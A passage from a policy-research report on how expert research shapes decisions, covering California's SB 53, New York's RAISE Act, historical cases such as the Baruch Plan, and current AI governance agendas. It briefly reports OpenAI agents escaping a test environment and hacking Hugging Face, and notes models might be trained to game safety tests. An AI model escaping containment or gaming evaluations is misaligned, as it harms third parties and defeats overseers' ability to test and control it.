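New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed even more. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to METR's idea, except that a state would have enforced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.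 New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

### Did companies accept what they already did?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* examined AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Most leading American developers had a safety framework before California's SB 53 required one, so complying took little extra work. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

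But existing practice is only part of the explanation. Meta had published a framework but refused to sign the EU code, and several companies with frameworks opposed SB 1047, which would have required a similar document. They seem to have accepted the duty to write and publish a framework but resisted anything that would let someone else judge it. Legislators who wanted a law to pass therefore had good reason to copy what companies already did, and the similarity between law and practice is partly a result of lobbying.

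METR had intended some of this, writing in 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough and that regulators could learn from companies' experience with them. Without these policies, California would probably still have passed a transparency law, but legislators would have had no tested model for its central requirement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the result, arguing that regulation should start with transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

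The weakness of this approach became clear in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy and removed the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. SB 53 did not prevent the change because it does not require such a commitment and lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

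METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if its competitors were pressing ahead, but only after it had tried everything else, including pushing hard for regulation, and admitted that its own work was no longer safe. METR hoped that governments would eventually hold every developer to the same limits. The American laws that followed require documents instead, so if one company paused, its competitors would not have to.

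### Enforcement and federal pre-emption in late 2026

The first serious test of SB 53 exposed a gap in its reporting rules. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener took this as evidence that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. New York might miss a similar incident, because its law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

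*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a new proposal, the Assure Act. Outside auditors would supply some of the verification promised under "trust but verify." The act would also cover more companies and regulate how they develop models.

New York is still building its enforcement system. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened a registration website on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. Incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law (Bot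 Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so outside researchers may learn little from them. Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027. In the EU, companies that signed the code have had to follow it since August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026, according to METR.

Congress could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

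In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft was stricter on audits than the state laws it would have suspended. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

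Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. That standard would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

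## What the influential research had in common

California and New York required AI developers to publish safety frameworks but not to promise a pause, although METR had proposed the two together. In several other cases, officials also adopted one part of a body of research and rejected another. Comparing the adopted and rejected parts helps explain why some research influences decisions, because the researchers, the officials and the timing were mostly the same for both.

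Seven traits are plausible explanations:

1. Pending choice: the research answered a question that a named body was deciding or would soon have to decide.
2. Ready remedy: officials could adopt a rule, a number or a plan without much further work.
3. Good timing: the researchers finished before or during a policy window.
4. Trusted carrier: someone the decision-makers already trusted brought the work to them.
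5. Strong evidence: opponents found it hard to dismiss.
6. Tolerable to the powerful: the proposal served a powerful interest, or at least did not threaten one.
7. Lasting instrument: the decision took a form that later officials would find hard to reverse.

The table includes one older failure, the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. A dash means there was no decision to reverse.

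| Proposal | Pending choice | Ready remedy | Good timing | Trusted carrier | Strong evidence | Tolerable to the powerful | Lasting instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basing bombers at home, 1953 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Adopted |
| Securing Soviet weapons, 1991 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Sped up a law |
| Recombinant DNA precautions, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Adopted |
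| Options for screening DNA orders, 2007 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Small influence |
| Expert panel on encryption, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Influence unclear |
| Risks of key escrow, 1997 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Gave opponents an argument |
| Selling radio licences, 1959 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Adopted 34 years later |
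| Design of radio auctions, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Adopted |
| Net neutrality, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Adopted, later struck down |
| Open access to broadband lines, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | – | Rejected |
| Bank charters for stablecoin issuers, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | – | Rejected |
| Blocking chipmaking machines, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Adopted |
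| Compute thresholds and published frameworks, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Adopted |
| Pausing when safeguards fall behind, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | – | Mostly dropped |
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | – | Rejected |

Many of these scores are debatable. For example, RAND's bomber study scores "Partly" on being tolerable to the powerful because it disrupted a plan the Air Force was already funding but left the bomber budget alone.

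### What separates success from failure

Proposals that threatened a powerful interest did worst. The final decision-makers rejected or heavily weakened all five in the table when they first considered them. The proposal to sell radio licences is the most revealing, because it failed in 1959 and succeeded in 1993 on much the same economic argument. By then Congress needed the money, and it exempted the broadcasters, who would probably have fought hardest.

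Hindsight can mislead here, because anyone explaining a failure can usually find an interest that the proposal threatened. Sometimes the threat was visible beforehand, as when the telephone and cable companies attacked the Harvard study of open access months before the FCC set it aside. But many Air Force officers resisted RAND's advice, and an observer in early 1953 might well have expected the Air Force to reject it too. Opposition from powerful interests therefore seems to predict failure better than its absence predicts success.

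A ready remedy and a trusted person or group to promote it seem necessary but not sufficient. All six proposals that officials adopted soon afterwards had both, but so did the proposals for open access, bank charters and the pause, which officials did not adopt soon afterwards. Where no powerful interest was firmly opposed, the more influential research differed mainly in offering a ready remedy. The 2007 study of DNA screening set out 17 options and recommended none, whereas the biologists who met at Asilomar told the NIH which precautions to require for which experiments. The 1996 encryption panel is an exception, because it made clear recommendations and had good access to officials, yet nobody can show that it changed much.

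Strong evidence does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The biologists had almost no data on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the NIH still followed much of their advice. Good timing does not distinguish them either, because every proposal in the table was ready in time, including Coase's, which was finished 34 years before the decision.

Officials choose a policy instrument when they adopt a proposal, so how long the instrument lasts cannot explain why they adopted it. It might explain why some decisions endure, but the record is mixed. The NIH's rules have lasted for fifty years as grant conditions, while Congress let the FCC's legal power to hold auctions lapse for more than two years. Decisions seem to last when later officials have little reason to undo them.

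Research on health policy gives some independent support for three of the traits. According to *How Can We Support the Use of Systematic Reviews in Policymaking?*, earlier reviews repeatedly found that officials used research more when they had personal contact with researchers, when the research arrived in time, and when it agreed with their beliefs and interests. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) updated this work and found 145 studies. *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange* reports that 63 of those studies mentioned good access to research and 49 mentioned collaboration with researchers. These counts don't measure how much difference each factor made.

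The technology itself may matter as much as the research, but none of the seven traits concerns it. Vermeer argues that governments can control a technology more easily when it depends on physical assets they can monitor. This may partly explain why chipmaking machines were easier to restrict than encryption.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee to study how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary, chaired it, and its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the atomic bomb. The committee chose five consultants to do the work: David Lilienthal, who headed a government electricity agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three business executives. They finished in less than eight weeks.

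The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide, from raw materials onwards. Countries would keep the safer activities. In the letter accompanying the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) explained that the committee preferred this to an agency with "merely police-like powers" over national programmes. The consultants offered their work "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".

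President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch kept most of the report but added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The report had not mentioned enforcement, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

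Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

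The Baruch Plan would almost certainly have failed even without Baruch's penalties. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan, and that a better policy process would probably not have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources while the Americans kept their bombs, and many American officials thought those bombs too useful to surrender.

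The Acheson-Lilienthal report was very successful by the standards of most policy research. It became the official US position less than five months after the committee's first meeting. But Byrnes and Truman could decide only what the United States would propose, and the plan also needed Stalin's agreement. A pending decision is therefore a much less valuable opportunity for researchers when the body asking for advice cannot make it alone.

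Later nuclear weapons agreements did better when they suited both sides. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Experts could still help, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits a network of scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These scientists agreed on concrete goals and knew both American officials and Soviet colleagues.

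### Testing the traits on mayors and cities

A randomised experiment can show what officials would have done without the research, which historical cases cannot show directly. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment, run at a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. An instructor showed a sample letter and described trials in which such letters had led more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to find out which ones sent reminders.

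Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than those who did not. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, because comparing attendees with non-attendees would have mixed the effect of the session with the effect of having a keen mayor. Among the uninvited, 31.7% of the officials interviewed said that their municipality sent reminders. The share was about four percentage points higher among the invited. Scaling up that difference to account for the invited mayors who did not attend gave an estimated effect of 10.3 points for those who did. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points.

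The conditions also favoured adoption. Reminder letters are cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and the mayors wanted more revenue. The mayors already trusted the host, the national confederation of municipalities. All these advantages were present for every invited mayor, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The session may also have worked just by drawing attention to the letters, whatever the trials had found.

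In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies of early childhood programmes. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much smaller than statistical theory would suggest. One study was about 11 times the size of another, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their earlier opinions. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

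American cities paid even less attention to the strength of their own evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails. The cities had helped design the trials, so the evidence was local, and the changes were cheap, but the cities kept using the new versions after only 27% of the trials.

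| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| It did better by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| It changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| It was a new letter or email | 12% (6 of 52) |

The gap between existing and new messages was 55 percentage points. Academics and staff at similar organisations had expected about 11 points. The cities usually stopped sending a new message without replacing it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia, because a city already has staff and a routine for sending its existing letters. They did not randomly choose which trials would use existing messages, so something else might explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city.

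This suggests defining a ready remedy more strictly, as one that fits into something the organisation already does. The NIH attached its DNA rules to grants it was already making, and the Commerce Department was already licensing exports when it restricted chipmaking machines. The 1946 plan, by contrast, needed a world authority that did not exist. But an organisation can take on something new if a law orders it to, as the FCC did when it held its first auction in 1994.

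Some experimental evidence also supports the value of personal contact. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a scheme that matches researchers with offices in the US Congress. Ten offices made 79 requests for evidence in a pilot, and in a later randomised trial the scheme affected the use of research in legislation. Some of that use may have been symbolic.

### Hard for whom to dismiss?

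How hard evidence is to dismiss depends partly on who is reading it. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

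The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both, compared with the 12% to 13% that Furnas and colleagues would have expected if party made no difference. Interest in different topics explains only part of this. For example, two think tanks on opposite sides cited 62 papers between them when writing about the minimum wage, but had only one in common. The left-leaning one cited research on how the gains are distributed, and the right-leaning one mostly cited research on lost jobs.

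Trust may be another part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 political insiders, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. They found that 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. We can't tell from citations which side learned more from science, since either could choose its position first and look for papers later. But evidence that convinces one party's staff may not convince the other's.

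Both parties cite a few of the same papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that these papers tended to be older and more highly cited by other scientists. They were common in public finance and healthcare and rare in research on climate, race and gender. In computer science, the overlap between the parties' citations was only 20% to 25% of what would be expected by chance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that both parties will rely on the same technical research.

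### Objections to the comparison

The largest problem is selection bias. Nearly all the cases are famous, and even the failures had the attention of senior officials, so a trait that successes and failures share could still be essential.

Suppose experts write 1,000 reports. Officials receive 100 of them through someone they trust and adopt 20, but never read the other 900. An investigator who can find only the 100 reports that officials discussed will see that all of them, adopted or not, had a trusted carrier. The investigator may conclude that the carrier made no difference, even though no report succeeded without one. For the same reason, the table probably understates the importance of a pending choice and a trusted carrier.

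Comparing parts of the same case reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study of American cities is less exposed to it, because DellaVigna and colleagues followed up every trial the team ran with the cities in the period, including the failures. Examples outside the sample can also suggest traits that the sample misses. Stix and Maas argue that nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to influence policy in the early 2000s because they quarrelled in public. Disagreement among experts may well be damaging, but the FCC was able to use the advice of the economists who designed the radio auctions even though they were working for rival companies.

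Another objection is that much of the evidence comes from people who took part, who remember briefings and breakfasts and so may exaggerate the importance of a trusted carrier. The best reply is that some of them played down their own role. Blaze thought the Clipper chip would have failed even without his paper, and Kwerel said that economists' arguments had not persuaded Congress to allow auctions. Documents also support some of the accounts, including the account of how the 10-litre limit passed from Asilomar into the NIH's rules. The story of the Harvard briefing on Soviet weapons depends much more on the participants' word.

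A sceptic could also argue that political demand explains nearly all of this research's influence. Officials who already want to act will ask for research, trust the people who supply it and find the evidence convincing. On this view, a pending choice and a trusted person to present the research are signs that officials have already made up their minds. Senator Nunn was looking for ways to secure Soviet weapons before Carter's briefing, and Governor Newsom asked for expert advice after deciding what he would not sign.

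The field studies partly answer this objection. Hjort and colleagues invited mayors at random, so the invited mayors were on average no keener to raise revenue than the others, but more of them adopted the letters. Interest from officials is not enough on its own, because the American cities had volunteered for their trials and still dropped most of the changes. Research seems to make the most difference when officials know what they want but not how to get it, as with the design of the radio auctions.

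Finally, influential research can be wrong. The American cities adopted changes that had done worse in trials almost as often as changes that had clearly done better. Had they adopted every change that worked, their average improvement would have been about three times as large. The NIH's first rules closely followed expert advice and turned out to be too strict. The seven traits can therefore help explain why officials take some advice, but they are not a guide to which advice is good.

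### When the traits conflict

A researcher cannot always have all seven traits. The people most likely to win officials' trust often depend on those officials. RAND, for example, got access to the Air Force's secrets but did not question its choice of bombers. The researchers behind the chip controls went further and joined the government, where they helped judge their own proposals. A carrier with close ties to one party may also lose influence when the other takes power.

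The 1996 encryption panel handled this problem best, because most of its members saw the government's secret evidence and the panel still publicly disagreed with the government. But its independence brought it little visible influence. The FCC found a cheaper solution for its auctions by hiring its own economist to assess proposals from economists the bidders were paying.

Good timing can conflict with strong evidence. A policy window may close within weeks, but the papers that both parties cite tend to be old. The consultants of 1946 had less than two months, and the biologists of 1975 had to recommend precautions before anyone had measured the risks. Researchers can reduce the conflict by starting early. Carnegie had been funding work on nuclear cooperation for years before the Soviet coup.

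Making a proposal acceptable to people in power can remove its most important part. Kwerel and Felker benefited from proposing less than Coase had, because selling licences was useful even without the rest of his plan. Gorton and Zhang had less room to compromise, because a milder proposal might have pleased Congress without solving the problem as they saw it.

Mistakes in a lasting policy instrument are slow to fix. The NIH could loosen its DNA rules without asking Congress, but it still took thirty months to make changes it knew it needed. California and New York have written a fixed compute threshold into law, although the researchers who suggested it warned that it would need to fall as algorithms improved.

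## Judging current AI governance research agendas

The same seven traits can help in judging research that is still under way, but a research agenda is a list of questions, which officials cannot adopt. A more useful test is whether the answers would reach someone who could act on them. An agenda that passes this test is more likely to influence a decision, but it could still be wrong or unimportant.

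Five agendas published between 2024 and 2026 cover much of the field. They deal with technical tools for regulators, the verification of international agreements, evidence for policy, the power of AI companies, and society's resilience to AI.

### The openings of 2026 and 2027

In late November 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic outlined a federal law on the strongest AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements:

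- risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little human involvement
- a slower pace for the most advanced AI

Amodei's proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That delay makes the proposal more credible than most corporate support for regulation, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

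Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want a bill on AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects little support from the White House. On 29 September, the Trump administration announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord, which six companies signed, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

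Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can control AI and notice when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, will publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Researchers who have not started work on those standards are probably too late to influence the first draft.

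Trump could veto a federal law, and he could also block the Compact because the G20 decides by consensus. The consultants who wrote the 1946 plan for atomic energy had the same problem, because the people who asked for their advice could not carry it out alone. Research may have a better chance of influencing smaller decisions. Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president, the AI Security Institute can publish its own test methods, and the British Parliament can pass a cyber security bill that is already before it.

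### What officials say they use

Burnham has been unusually open about his sources. The Prime Minister's Office says he spoke to the AI Security Institute, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked the institute to publish the letter that briefed him on the risks. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

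The letter probably did not give Burnham the idea for the Compact, because he had already offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Publishing the letter on the day of a major announcement also looks partly like symbolic use. But the announcement named no university or think tank among his sources, so an outside researcher who wants to influence Burnham should probably start with the institute's staff.

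Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan during his five months in Trump's White House. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the problem he saw in government was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. Ball thinks that AI could leave many people worse off even as economies grow, and that companies are responsible for reducing some well-known dangers. But he opposes most proposals for regulation, because "regulation invites path dependency" and could lock in a bad outcome. He thinks people are still far from understanding the shape of the long-term problem.

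An official who thinks like Ball would rather have research that clarifies the problem, or a measure that is easy to undo, than a licensing system. Ball would count permanence against a proposal, although researchers usually hope for a lasting law.

Like several designers of the chip controls, Ball is a policy writer who took a White House job. He is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Presidents of both parties seem to bring in ideas partly by hiring the people who have them. But Ball's account does not show which research changed the Action Plan, and Weiss's interviews with mental health officials suggest that he might not know.

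### Tools for regulators

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, lists technical problems that make rules on AI hard to write and enforce. These include how outsiders can assess a model, get enough access to test it and verify what its developer says about it. For example, an auditor may need to confirm that a company released the same model it tested, without being able to copy the model.

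The AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and NIST could all use the answers. Amodei's plan for testing and auditing would need many of the same tools. Companies have little reason to oppose better tests, but they would probably resist letting anyone else use the results to stop a release.

AI governance research has few answers ready for officials to use. Safety frameworks rely on testing a model's abilities before release, but *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) says these tests have limited power to predict risk, because harm also depends on how widely people use a model and what they connect it to. Companies might also train models to do well on the tests. Barnard and Robertson compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research questions written soon after President Biden's AI order. Officials who need a test by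 a certain date may therefore adopt one that does not measure the danger.

Reuel and colleagues' list, like the 2007 study of synthetic DNA, has the weakness of making no recommendations. They could reasonably reply that they were writing for researchers, and that a law cannot sensibly require a tool that does not exist. For example, the American DNA screening policy of November 2026 depends on software that NIST can verify, which somebody had to develop first.

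Technical governance also has people with experience in bringing research to policymakers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford, employed several of the researchers who developed the case for compute thresholds. Technical governance is the agenda most likely to lead to instrumental use, mainly in standards and test methods that few voters will hear about.

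### Verifying a halt or a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, sets out questions about how governments could build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would need to know where AI chips are, what their owners are using them for, and whether anyone is hiding a data centre. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to limit how much computation developers could use to train AI.

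MIRI has therefore developed a remedy further than most of the field. But neither government is considering a halt, and MIRI acknowledged that the political will did not exist. AI companies would fight a halt harder than any other proposal here, and each government would fear that the other was cheating. Hatz's review of research on nuclear lessons for AI includes the objection that AI is digital and hard to detect. Another study in the review, by Ding, found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Letting inspectors into data centres could expose secrets too.

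Barnard and Robertson doubt that international agreements on AI will matter much. They point out that India, Pakistan and Israel wanted nuclear weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They are right to warn that countries can refuse to join, but very few countries can currently train the most advanced models, so an agreement among those few would cover most of the danger.

A paced slowdown would be easier to arrange, because a wait of 60 to 90 days would at first apply to a handful of American companies, and an evaluator inside each one could see whether it was waiting. The international part of Amodei's plan is harder, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union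 concluded about the Baruch Plan. China could object to Amodei's plan for the same reason. Amodei says the White House has established a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is a small first step.

MIRI's researchers could answer that a short delay would not solve the problem as they see it, just as Gorton and Zhang thought safer reserves would not stop runs on stablecoins. They could add that a shock can suddenly make radical ideas respectable, as the atomic bomb did for international ownership of the atomic industry in 1946. A halt is still very unlikely in 2027, but the possibility of a shock is a good reason to work on verification now, because the tools would take years to develop and a shock might leave governments only weeks to choose a policy. Researchers who present the tools separately from the halt will probably find more officials willing to try them.

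### Evidence as a policy goal

The evidence agenda fits the traits more clearly than any other agenda. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) observe that evidence does not automatically inform policy, and ask what should count as good evidence about AI and how governments can get more of it. Their proposals include having companies disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who test models, and monitoring harm after release.

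Legislators could adopt these measures quickly, and some already have. Three of the twenty authors, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, led the expert group whose advice California used in its 2025 law. Another, Alondra Nelson, ran the White House science office under Biden. A federal disclosure law would suit a new Congress that wants to act on AI but has not agreed on stricter rules. Some companies would oppose it, but the largest have already promised audits in the White House accord.

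The record of past research gives less support to the idea that better evidence leads to better decisions. American cities largely ignored the results of their own trials, and the two parties in Congress mostly cite different papers. Officials might also use a demand for evidence as an excuse to wait, especially when the companies they might regulate hold most of the data.

The best reply is that Bommasani and colleagues want governments to act in order to get evidence. Officials do not have to prove that a model is dangerous before they require its developer to report accidents. The weakness is that Congress could pass a disclosure law, announce that it had dealt with AI, and never give anyone the authority to act on what companies disclosed. The agenda has the best chance of producing a law in 2027 or 2028, but that law might reduce the demand for a stronger one.

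### Power and accountability

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, studies who gains power from AI and how the public can limit that power. It covers labour, competition, privacy, climate and biometrics as well as safety. *Artificial Power* (June 2025) argues that the central question is whether a few companies should have so much control over how people live and work. The institute published *Reframing Impact* in January 2026, ahead of that year's AI summit in India.

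Many bodies could act on this research, including competition agencies, state legislatures, trade unions and the local councils that decide whether to allow data centres. Some of the remedies are also familiar. In 2024 AI Now examined what AI regulators could learn from the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

The main obstacle is that the agenda openly threatens the largest AI companies, and proposals that threatened a powerful interest did worst in the past. AI Now's connections are also mostly on the left. Several of its leaders advised Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Even on the left, it may struggle to find allies who follow the technology closely. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with advanced AI, though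 AI Now is itself something of a counterexample.

Its timing is good. Democrats will choose the witnesses at congressional hearings from January, and one observer told Stanton that midterm voters had signalled that they are "unhappy about AI". Hearings could spread AI Now's account of the problem even if no bill passes.

AI Now could reasonably say that avoiding a fight with the companies would defeat its purpose, and that powerful interests do not always agree. Google and Netflix supported net neutrality when it suited them, and some large company may want rules that restrain its rivals. AI Now could therefore succeed on particular questions, such as a merger or a cloud computing contract. A broad federal law against concentrated power in AI is unlikely while Trump is president, so the agenda's influence will probably be conceptual in Washington and more direct in states and cities.

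### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinion about AI by two questions, whether AI can transform society and whether slow-moving institutions will limit how fast it does so. STABL answers yes to both. People who answer yes only to the first expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People who answer yes only to the second often try to protect existing professions and rules from AI.

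In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Many critics of the hype only point out this delay. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. They also plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself, track benefits and harms, study disruption to jobs, and look for ways to make society more resilient.

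The agenda contains few answers so far. It also lacks an obvious decision-maker, because hospitals, utilities, courts and regulators would all have to act separately. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) take a narrower subject in *Load-Bearing*, warning that the operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. This work may be easier to use, because those operators already have regulators and safety routines, and Bob Kolasky used to run the federal centre that assessed such risks.

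The most immediate opportunity is in Britain. Officials there suspect that AI enabled a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. After the attack, the government promised to pass a bill that would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will also propose a review of whether the rules should cover its own services. Researchers could influence that review by showing which services are most exposed and what protecting them would cost.

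Hardly anyone powerful opposes resilience, partly because the word is vague. AI companies may find it especially attractive because other people would do much of the work. The most likely obstacle is inertia, which also seems to have led American cities to drop most of the new letters they had tested. A hospital may likewise drop a new AI safety exercise unless someone makes it part of an inspection the hospital already has to pass.

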